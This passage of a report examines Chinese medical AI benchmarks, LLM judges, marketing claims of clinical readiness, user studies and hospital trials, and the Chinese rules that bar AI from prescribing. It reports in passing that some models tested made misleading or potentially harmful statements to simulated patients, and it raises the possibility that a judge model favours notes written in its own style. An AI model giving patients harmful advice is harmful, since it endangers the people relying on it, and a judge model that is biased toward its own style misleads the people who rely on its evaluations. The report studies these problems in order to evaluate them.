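Many models did much worse overall on the Chinese cases than on the public ones, but not because their clinical decisions were worse. With images, Claude-Opus-5.5 at the high setting passed 38.5% of the public cases and 39.1% of the Chinese ones on clinical decisions, but its tool-use score fell from 55.1% to 29.5%. HY-4, a model from the Chinese company Tencent, made better clinical decisions than either GPT model but passed fewer consultations because its tool use was worse.

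The lower scores may not be due to language, because the two sets of cases also differ in their sources and in the number and quality of their images. The Chinese patients' own photos and reports were harder to use than the journals' images, and 30 of the 36 configurations tested both ways scored lower overall with images than with text.

Keeping the Chinese cases private protects patients and makes contamination less likely, but it also prevents outside researchers from checking these results or looking for mistakes in the reference answers. Outsiders can check the public cases, but models may have seen the journal articles in training, and the researchers didn't measure how much this helped.

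Ant also has a commercial interest in this field through its consumer health app, AQ. Ant didn't include a model of its own in the comparison, so the ranking doesn't promote its product the way CSEDB's ranking promoted MedGPT. But if Ant later published a score for AQ on the Chinese cases, nobody outside the company could reproduce it.

### More questions, better decisions and more errors

Models that asked more questions tended to make better clinical decisions. Across the 36 configurations with detailed results on the public cases, the correlation between the average number of questions and the clinical decision pass rate was about 0.87. Some of these configurations are the same model at different settings, so they aren't fully independent.

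The models that asked more questions also tended to make more medical errors in what they told patients. The table gives the share of consultations with at least one statement that a panel of LLM judges rated as moderately misleading or potentially harmful.

| Model | Questions per case | Characters written to the patient | Clinical decisions passed (%) | Consultations with an error (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
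| GPT-6-Luna (high) | 8.5 | 4,700 | 14.7 | Under 1 |
| GPT-6-Astra (high) | 13.5 | 7,500 | 30.2 | 0.2 |
| Qwen3.8-27B (xhigh) | 14.4 | 9,300 | 30.6 | 24 |
| Qwen3.8-Max (high) | 23.1 | 16,100 | 41.6 | 8.8 |
| Claude-Opus-5 (max) | 24.2 | 11,500 | 41.7 | 8 |
| MiniMax-M3.1-Flash (high) | 26.7 | 19,100 | 43.1 | 54 |

The number of questions a model asks is much less strongly linked to its errors than to its decisions. The correlation with errors is about 0.5, and it drops to about 0.3 without MiniMax. Qwen3.8-27B asked about as many questions as GPT-6-Astra but made an error in roughly a quarter of its consultations.

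Neither correlation shows that asking questions causes the difference. A question can reveal a fact that improves the plan, but a more capable model may also ask more questions and make better plans for other reasons. Models that ask more also write more, and a longer reply contains more statements that could be wrong. Length can't fully explain the errors, because Qwen3.8-Max wrote about twice as much as GPT-6-Astra but had errors in over 40 times as many consultations.

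To test whether asking more questions has a causal effect, researchers would need to vary how many questions the same model asks and keep everything else the same. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash asked more questions, made better clinical decisions and made slightly more errors at the high reasoning setting than at max, but this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the questions, because the setting also affects everything else the model does.

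### Checks on the patient and the judges

Three language models rated the simulated patient. By their ratings, 98% to nearly 100% of its replies agreed with the facts in the script, and it completed 98% to 99% of its agenda. One of the three, Gemini 3.8 Flash, also played the patient, and its ratings were the highest on both measures.

The accuracy check covers only statements that the judges could compare with the script. It leaves out anything the simulated patient made up about subjects the script doesn't mention, where a simulator is most likely to invent things. The researchers also acknowledge that they didn't test whether the simulated patient behaves like a real one, and that a different simulator might favour different models.

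To check the scoring, TeleMedBench had the LLM judges score the same consultations three times for each of four models. Between 90% and 94% of consultations received the same overall verdict every time. Much of this agreement could arise by chance, because most consultations fail. Qwen3.8-Max, for example, passed only 6.4%. A judge that passed 6.4% of consultations at random would still give the same verdict all three times for about 82% of them.

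Repeated scoring also can't show whether the verdicts are right, and the paper doesn't report how often physicians agree with the judges. GPT-6.1-Sol, one of the highest-scoring models, helped judge clinical decisions and most of tool use. Any preference for notes written in its own style would help OpenAI's models. That style can't be a strict requirement, however, since 89% of Kimi-K3.1-Pro's notes also passed.

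The top models' scores are too close to rank them. In three text-only runs on the public cases, GPT-6-Astra (high) and Claude-Opus-5.5 (max) both averaged 21.1%. GPT-6-Astra scored 24.3% in a separate text-only run at a higher reasoning setting, slightly above the best score in the main comparison, but it scored lower at its highest setting.

### How doctors score on similar tests

The paper gives no scores for doctors, so it isn't clear how far 23.4% is below what a doctor would score. Doctors often disagree about treatment, and some would probably fail on the format of their notes too. Two other benchmarks from 2026, both built from real Chinese online consultations, include results for doctors.

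*MedConsultBench* (Qiao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) is a test built from 35,792 consultations, with four fixed stages: history-taking, diagnosis, treatment and follow-up questions. Its simulated patient reveals a fact only when the doctor model's question matches one of 100 types of question that real doctors ask. The patient brings up new constraints, such as the cost of a drug, only in the last stage, whereas TeleMedBench's patient can raise concerns at any time.

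That last stage was the hardest for all 19 models. The best, Gemini 3 Pro, adapted the treatment successfully in 49% of cases, compared with 81% for a baseline taken from real consultations. The baseline may overstate the doctors' performance, because Qiao and colleagues also used real consultations to decide which questions a model should ask and in what order. As in TeleMedBench, adding requirements lowered the scores. Gemini's score fell from 0.76 on a static test to 0.52 when the questioning, the safety of the treatment and the follow-up also counted.

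*MedRealMM* (Zhou, Shi and colleagues, 2026) compares models with doctors more directly. The benchmark comes from JD Health, a large Chinese online healthcare company, and the Shanghai laboratory that runs MedBench. It has 5,620 consultations in which patients sent images. The model is given a real conversation up to a difficult point and writes only the next reply. A rubric adds points for useful content and deducts them for unsafe or unsupported statements.

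On a sample of 200 cases, the doctors' original replies scored 50.3%, almost the same as Claude Opus 4.7's 50.7%. Other doctors, who had plenty of time and could look things up, scored 60.1%. On the full benchmark, the original doctors scored higher than every model. Two Claude models met more of the positive criteria than the doctors, but they also made more of the mistakes that lose points.

The clearest gap was in history-taking. At points where the doctor needed more information, the doctors' original replies scored about 70%, and every model scored below 50%. A language model that could see the doctor's reply drafted each rubric, so the rubrics may favour the questions the doctor asked. Physicians revised the rubrics to reduce this problem, but probably didn't remove it completely.

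Zhou and colleagues also had physicians score 200 of Claude's replies using the same rubrics. The physicians agreed fairly well with three LLM judges on individual criteria, but they gave Claude 59.5% overall, while the judges gave it 49% to 53%. If TeleMedBench's judges are similarly strict, its all-must-pass rule would magnify the effect on scores, because one harsh verdict fails the whole consultation.

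## From benchmark scores to claims of clinical readiness

Researchers built MedBench and CMB to compare models, but companies also use the scores to tell hospitals, patients and investors that a product is fit for clinical work. A score supports that claim only if it predicts what happens when real people use the product. In a randomised Oxford study that tested this directly, neither exam scores nor tests with simulated users predicted this well.

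### How a score becomes a claim

The table compares five claims with the tests behind them. The claims' wording comes from Zhitong Finance's May 2024 report on the healthcare technology company Yidu Tech, Huanqiu's *微医医疗大模型领跑MedBench 4.0综合榜单* on the online healthcare company WeDoctor, MedAIBase's model card for AntAngelMed, the PR Newswire release about MedGPT, and the SparseDoctor paper by Zhang and colleagues.

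| Model | Wording of the claim | What the test involved |
|---|---|---|
| Yidu's model | First place was "fully demonstrating its medical expertise" | Exam questions, written cases and text processing on the 2024 MedBench platform |
| WeDoctor's model | Its ability to assist clinicians and its reliability "have been verified" | MedBench v4, with first place for multimodal models and top-three places for text and agents |
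| AntAngelMed | First place highlights its "professionalism, safety, and clinical applicability" | 36 text datasets on MedBench |
| MedGPT | The benchmark assesses "how well AI models perform in real-world clinical settings" | Written answers to CSEDB's 2,069 questions, with no patients |
| SparseDoctor | The tests "comprehensively evaluate the conversational ability" of the model | 19,365 multiple-choice questions |

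The AntAngelMed card presents a ranking as a statement about safety. But a model that leads on MedBench's multiple-choice safety questions has only picked more right answers than its rivals, which doesn't show that it gives safe advice. MedBench has no dimension for "clinical applicability". The card also cites MedBench's "self-assessment" leaderboard, which presumably relies on answers that developers generate and upload themselves.

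But Jiang and colleagues, most of them from MedBench's laboratory, reported "significant vulnerabilities" in the ten leading models they studied, including AntAngelMed.

A model can also rank first without a high score. Ding and colleagues refer to "benchmarked clinical readiness" in their abstract, but the best multimodal model in their MedBench v4 results scored 54.9 out of 100. WeDoctor's model may have scored higher, but a hospital can't tell from a rank how often a model misreads a scan.

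Zhitong Finance pointed out that Yidu's model, with 61.3, was the first medical model to score over 60 on MedBench. MedBench has no pass mark, though Chinese readers may take 60 for one because it is the pass mark in the licensing exam. A MedBench score of 61.3 also has no equivalent in any exam that doctors take.

In the MedGPT release, Future Doctor, the named developer (the press contact has a Medlinker address), also claims that MedGPT reached 96% diagnostic agreement with attending physicians in 2023 in "trials involving real patients". This would be more relevant to clinical readiness than any CSEDB score, but the release doesn't give the number of patients, the rule for deciding that two diagnoses agreed, or the patients' illnesses, and agreement is much easier to reach if most of them have simple illnesses such as colds.

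The company also says that MedGPT's accuracy improves by 1.2% to 1.5% a month. At that rate, it would rise from 96% to over 100% in about four months, so the monthly figure must refer to some other measure.

SparseDoctor has the clearest mismatch between what is claimed and what was tested. Zhang and colleagues call it a "Chat Doctor" and compare it mainly with models built for dialogue. But they tested it only on CMB-Exam, CMExam and the medical part of CMMLU, a general Chinese exam benchmark, so the model never had to ask a question or respond to a patient. The results support the narrower claim that the new training method raised average accuracy on exam questions from 62.2% to 64.5%.

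Public bodies use MedBench too. Zhejiang province's Health Information Center, a government body, developed AntAngelMed with Ant Healthcare and another company, and the model's publicity relies partly on MedBench. Shanghai's authorities have gone further by designating MedBench for preliminary technical assessments. Public examples of hospitals choosing a system by its MedBench rank are hard to find, perhaps because hospitals rarely explain how they choose software.

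### A review of 39 benchmarks

*Knowledge-Practice Performance Gap in Clinical Large Language Models* (Gong, Bang and colleagues, 2025) reviews 39 medical benchmarks published up to August 2025, eight of them from China. It classes 21 as tests of knowledge, 15 as tests of practice and three as a mixture.

Leading models scored between 84% and 90% on American licensing questions. In their review, Gong, Bang and colleagues highlight lower scores on tests of clinical practice: about 46% on DiagnosisArena, a set of difficult diagnostic cases; 60% on OpenAI's HealthBench; and 70% on MedAgentBench, where agents carry out tasks in medical records. They call exam scores "insufficient and misleading proxies for clinical readiness" and conclude that using models without human oversight isn't currently justifiable.

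The recommendation is sensible, but the gap is hard to interpret. The two ranges come from different tests with different scoring rules, and the review didn't pool them. HealthBench's 60%, for example, is the share of rubric points a model earned, not the share of patients it handled correctly. A model's score can also fall from 90% to 60% between two tests because the second is harder.

The "practice" tests are also benchmarks. Gong, Bang and colleagues count CSEDB as a practice test, although models give one answer to each written case. They cite an earlier review which found that only 5% of 761 evaluation studies used data from real patient care. Comparing two kinds of benchmark can't show whether either kind predicts performance with real people, so researchers have to test that by having real people use the same models.

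### What happened when 1,298 people used a model

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) did this with 1,298 adults in the UK. Three doctors wrote ten everyday scenarios, such as a sudden severe headache, and agreed on the right level of care for each, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that might explain the symptoms.

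Bean and colleagues randomly assigned participants to use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to a control group that could use whatever they would normally use at home, usually a search engine or a trusted website. Each participant imagined being the patient in up to two scenarios, then chose a level of care and named the conditions they had considered.

The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the models, and ran the experiment again with GPT-4o playing the participants.

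| Who gave the answer | Named a relevant condition (%) | Chose the right level of care (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Model, given the whole scenario | 94.9 | 56.3 |
| Model, at some point while talking with a participant | 66–73 | – |
| Participant, after using a model | Under 34.5 | Under 44.2 |
| Simulated participant, after using a model | 60.7 | 57.3 |

Participants who used a model did no better than the control group at choosing the level of care, and they did worse at naming relevant conditions. The control group's odds of naming one were 1.76 times higher.

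The table shows two separate losses. The models named a relevant condition about 26 percentage points less often in conversation than when they had the whole scenario. In a sample of 30 conversations, 16 participants left out important information in their first message, and only seven of those mentioned more symptoms later. Tests of history-taking are meant to measure this problem.

The second loss was larger, at 34 points or more. Participants often left a relevant condition out of their answer even when a model had mentioned it. The models suggested an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, only about a third of which were on the doctors' list, and participants were barely better than chance at picking the right ones. Part of the drop arises because participants named fewer conditions than the models, 1.3 on average. Still, benchmarks such as MAQuE and MedDialBench can't measure this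 loss, because they end with a model's diagnosis. TeleMedBench scores the doctor model's replies to the patient, but not what the patient understands or does afterwards.

Small differences in wording also changed the model's advice. Two participants described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar messages. The model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

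Bean and colleagues then checked whether ordinary tests would have predicted these results. They scored the models on 236 questions about the same conditions from MedQA, the American exam dataset. The exam scores were largely unrelated to how well participants did. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the questions about a condition while fewer than 20% of its users gave the right answer.

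Simulated participants were only a little more useful. For the level of care, the regression slope between simulated and real scores was 0.33 for GPT-4o, 0.31 for Llama 3 and 0.20 for Command R+. A slope of 0.33 means that when simulated participants did ten points better on one scenario than on another, real participants did only about three points better. For naming conditions, the slopes were close to zero or slightly negative. With only ten scenarios per model, these estimates are imprecise.

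The simulated participants also behaved too consistently. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten runs chose the right level of care or all ten chose the wrong one. Real people given the same scenario varied much more.

These results may not apply directly to Chinese consultations in late 2026, because the participants weren't ill, the scenarios were British, and the models date from 2024. MedBench v5's text cases suggest that newer models ask more questions, which could reduce the first loss. It is unclear whether they are also better at getting people to act on good advice. The simulated participants also followed only a short prompt. A more detailed simulated patient, like TeleMedBench's, might predict better, but its makers haven't tested it against real patients.

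### Trials in Chinese hospitals

In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, Tao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested a chatbot called PreA on real patients in two large hospitals, one in Guilin and one in Gansu province. PreA runs on a small OpenAI model. It interviews patients on their phones before they see a specialist, then writes a report with their history, possible diagnoses and suggested tests.

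The trial included 2,069 patients and 111 specialists in 24 disciplines. Tao and colleagues randomly assigned patients to use PreA alone, use it with help from staff, or see the specialist without using it. The results with and without staff help were almost the same, so the table leaves out the group that had help.

| Outcome (average) | PreA alone | No PreA |
|---|---|---|
| Patient's time with the chatbot | 3.5 minutes | None |
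| Specialist's time reading the report | 0.25 minutes | 0.07 minutes |
| Consultation with the specialist | 3.14 minutes | 4.41 minutes |
| Specialists' rating of the report (1 to 5) | 3.69 | 1.73 |
| Patients' rating of how easy communication was (1 to 5) | 3.99 | 3.44 |

PreA shortened consultations by 28.7%, or by about 24% when the specialist's reading time is included. This matters in a hospital where doctors see more than 25 patients a shift. Participating doctors also saw 15% more patients per shift than similar colleagues outside the trial, though this comparison wasn't randomised.

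The ratings are weaker evidence. The report in the group without PreA contained only the patient's age and sex, so specialists were likely to prefer PreA's reports. Patients also knew whether they had used the chatbot, which could have affected their answers.

The trial didn't measure whether diagnoses were correct or whether patients recovered. The researchers checked whether PreA changed what doctors wrote. They used a program to distinguish the notes of doctors who had seen a PreA report from the notes of doctors who hadn't, and it did little better than chance. Tao and colleagues take this as evidence that doctors weren't simply copying the chatbot, but it also means there is no sign that PreA improved the doctors' decisions.

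PreA's diagnosis agreed with the specialist's in 66.7% of the cases the researchers compared. In most of the others, the specialist hadn't written down a diagnosis. Expert reviewers gave PreA's diagnoses 4.49 out of 5 and the doctors' notes 2.49, but these scores included blank notes. The scores are therefore stronger evidence of poor record-keeping by busy doctors than of better diagnosis by PreA.

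*A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare* (2026) describes a trade-off in choosing which outcome to measure in any trial of a medical language model. A change in consultation time is easy to attribute to the model, but it matters less than an outcome such as death, which has many other causes.

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (2026) reports a trial in Kenya that measured an outcome closer to patients' health, treatment failure within 14 days. Researchers randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without a language model and enrolled 9,691 patients. Treatment failed in 2.2% of patients in the group with the model and 2.0% in the other. After statistical adjustment, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the model, but the confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The researchers found no sign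 of harm and concluded that any benefit is probably modest. Kenyan clinics differ from Chinese hospitals, but the result is a reason not to assume that an assistant that looks useful improves patients' health.

Other Chinese studies cover narrower questions or use weaker designs. *A community-codesigned LLM-powered chatbot for primary care* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of a related chatbot, which Tao and colleagues describe as intended for home use in poorer communities. *Preliminary Evaluation of a Large Language Model–Powered Chatbot for Osteoporosis Self-Management Education* (Huang, Xin and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that randomly assigned adults with osteoporosis at a large hospital to a chatbot or to traditional health education. The paper calls the trial formative, meaning that it mainly tested whether the approach was workable.

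*Performance and Effectiveness of DeepSeek in Assisting Diagnosis* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a retrospective study in Guangzhou, examined whether DeepSeek could help intern physicians diagnose 200 critically ill patients. Because the study was retrospective, the model's advice couldn't affect anyone's care. This design is safer than a trial and uses real records, but the model still works from information that somebody else has collected.

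Trials of language models remain scarce across medicine. A review described in KeAi's *Clinical trials on AI language model use in digestive healthcare* (2026) found only 14 randomised trials in digestive disease worldwide, and researchers had published the results of four. Most of the 14 took place in China and the United States.

### What Chinese rules reserve for doctors

China regulates medical AI software as a device and online consultations as medical practice. A draft guide for inspectors in Beijing, *北京市人工智能医疗器械生产质量管理规范检查指南（征求意见稿）* (2023), defines an AI medical device by its intended medical use and places standalone AI software in Class II or Class III, the two higher-risk classes. Under China's national device regulations, a manufacturer has to register such a product before selling it, and normally has to show that it is safe and effective through a clinical trial or clinical data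 on a comparable device.

The Beijing draft also requires different people to label the data, review the labels and settle disagreements. CSEDB did not separate these roles in most departments.

The definition of a medical device is open to some interpretation. A general chatbot is probably not a medical device when a hospital uses it to rewrite letters, but it might be one when the hospital uses it to suggest diagnoses.

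The rules on practice are stricter about what software may do. In February 2022, the National Health Commission and the national administration for traditional Chinese medicine issued *互联网诊疗监管细则（试行）*, trial rules for supervising online diagnosis and treatment. As quoted in a newspaper report, *禁止医院用AI生成处方，多年前已有此类规定* (2025), the rules forbid AI software to impersonate or replace the doctor in providing care. The doctor who sees the patient must write the prescription personally, and automatic generation by AI is "strictly prohibited".

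The national ban on AI prescriptions was already three years old when Hunan province repeated it in February 2025, in a notice that also requires online hospitals to use the province's electronic prescription system. Radio Free Asia's *Officials in China's Hunan ban online doctors from using AI prescriptions* (2025) nonetheless presents the ban as a response to the rush to adopt generative AI.

None of these provisions gives a benchmark score legal weight. The closest is Shanghai's designation of MedBench, but that is for a preliminary technical assessment, which doesn't license a model to treat patients. Huanqiu's article on WeDoctor also links MedBench 4.0 to *卫生健康行业人工智能应用场景参考指引*, an official list of possible uses of AI in healthcare. The list is a reference guide that describes software for assisting doctors with tasks such as reading scans, and a test that covers those tasks doesn't authorise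 a model to perform them.

The rules also don't match what the newest benchmarks test. In TeleMedBench, the doctor model orders medication and closes the consultation by itself, which a Chinese online clinic couldn't legally allow even with a perfect score. The rules do allow a doctor to work with a model, but TeleMedBench, MedBench and CMB don't test that combination. The Oxford study suggests that a model's own score may be a poor guide to how well the two perform together. Doctors are better placed than the public to judge a model's suggestions, but Bean and colleagues cite earlier research in which physicians with a language model did only slightly better than physicians without one, and worse than the model alone.

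### Benchmarks as a first filter

Trials are too slow to be the only form of testing. Bean and colleagues finished collecting data in October 2024 and published in February 2026, by which time newer models had replaced all three they tested. Nobody can run a study with 1,298 people for every new model, whereas a benchmark can compare dozens of models on the same cases.

A benchmark can also test for dangers that are too rare for most trials to detect. If none of the 691 patients who used PreA alone had suffered a particular harm, the true rate could still, by the rule of three, be as high as 3/691, or about one patient in 230. That rate would be far too high for a fatal drug interaction. A benchmark can present a model with hundreds of dangerous drug combinations in an afternoon without putting anyone at risk.

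A bad benchmark result is more informative about clinical readiness than a good one. A model that prescribes penicillin after reading about a severe penicillin allergy shouldn't go on to a trial, but avoiding the drug is not enough to show that it is safe with patients.

But a benchmark works as a filter only if models fail it for medical reasons. BianQue-2 failed CMB-Exam largely because of how it formatted its answers, and Claude-Opus-5 failed most TeleMedBench consultations because of how it formatted its notes. A hospital that screened models by overall score could reject a good one for an easily fixed fault. Tests on which every leading model scores about the same, such as CMB-Exam, filter out almost nothing.

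PreA's development is an example of a filter in use. Before the trial, Tao and colleagues trained a second version on 515 recorded consultations from local clinics and tested both versions on 300 simulated patients. Experts rated the original's diagnoses 4.67 out of 5 and the retrained version's 2.47. The retrained version had picked up the local doctors' habits, such as skipping questions that guidelines recommend, and it gave no diagnosis in 30% of cases. Benchmarks that treat real doctors' replies as the correct answer could give high scores to models with the same habits.

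The researchers tested only the original version with real patients in the hospitals, so the trial can't confirm that the version chosen through simulation was the better one. But the rejected version often gave no diagnosis, so it was clearly reasonable to keep it away from patients.

Benchmark scores alone can't support a claim of clinical readiness, because readiness also depends on people and workplaces that a benchmark leaves out. PreA's benefit depended on specialists being willing to spend 15 seconds reading a report. In the Oxford study, models that could identify the illness almost every time didn't help the public identify it. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, pooled studies of clinicians working with models and found the evidence "preliminary yet highly uncertain". They recommend trials at several hospitals, within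 normal working routines, that give priority to safety and errors. In a statement about the Oxford study, the Oxford Internet Institute compares such testing to the clinical trials required for new medicines.

The comparison with medicines is imperfect because a model can change every few months, while a drug's formula stays the same. A hospital that replaces the model inside a tested product would have to decide how much of the old evidence still applies. Benchmarks could help by showing whether the new model does worse on the same cases, but they can't supply the original evidence. Even a successful trial supports only a narrow claim. PreA shortened consultations in two busy hospitals in western China, but this doesn't show that it is ready to diagnose patients by itself.
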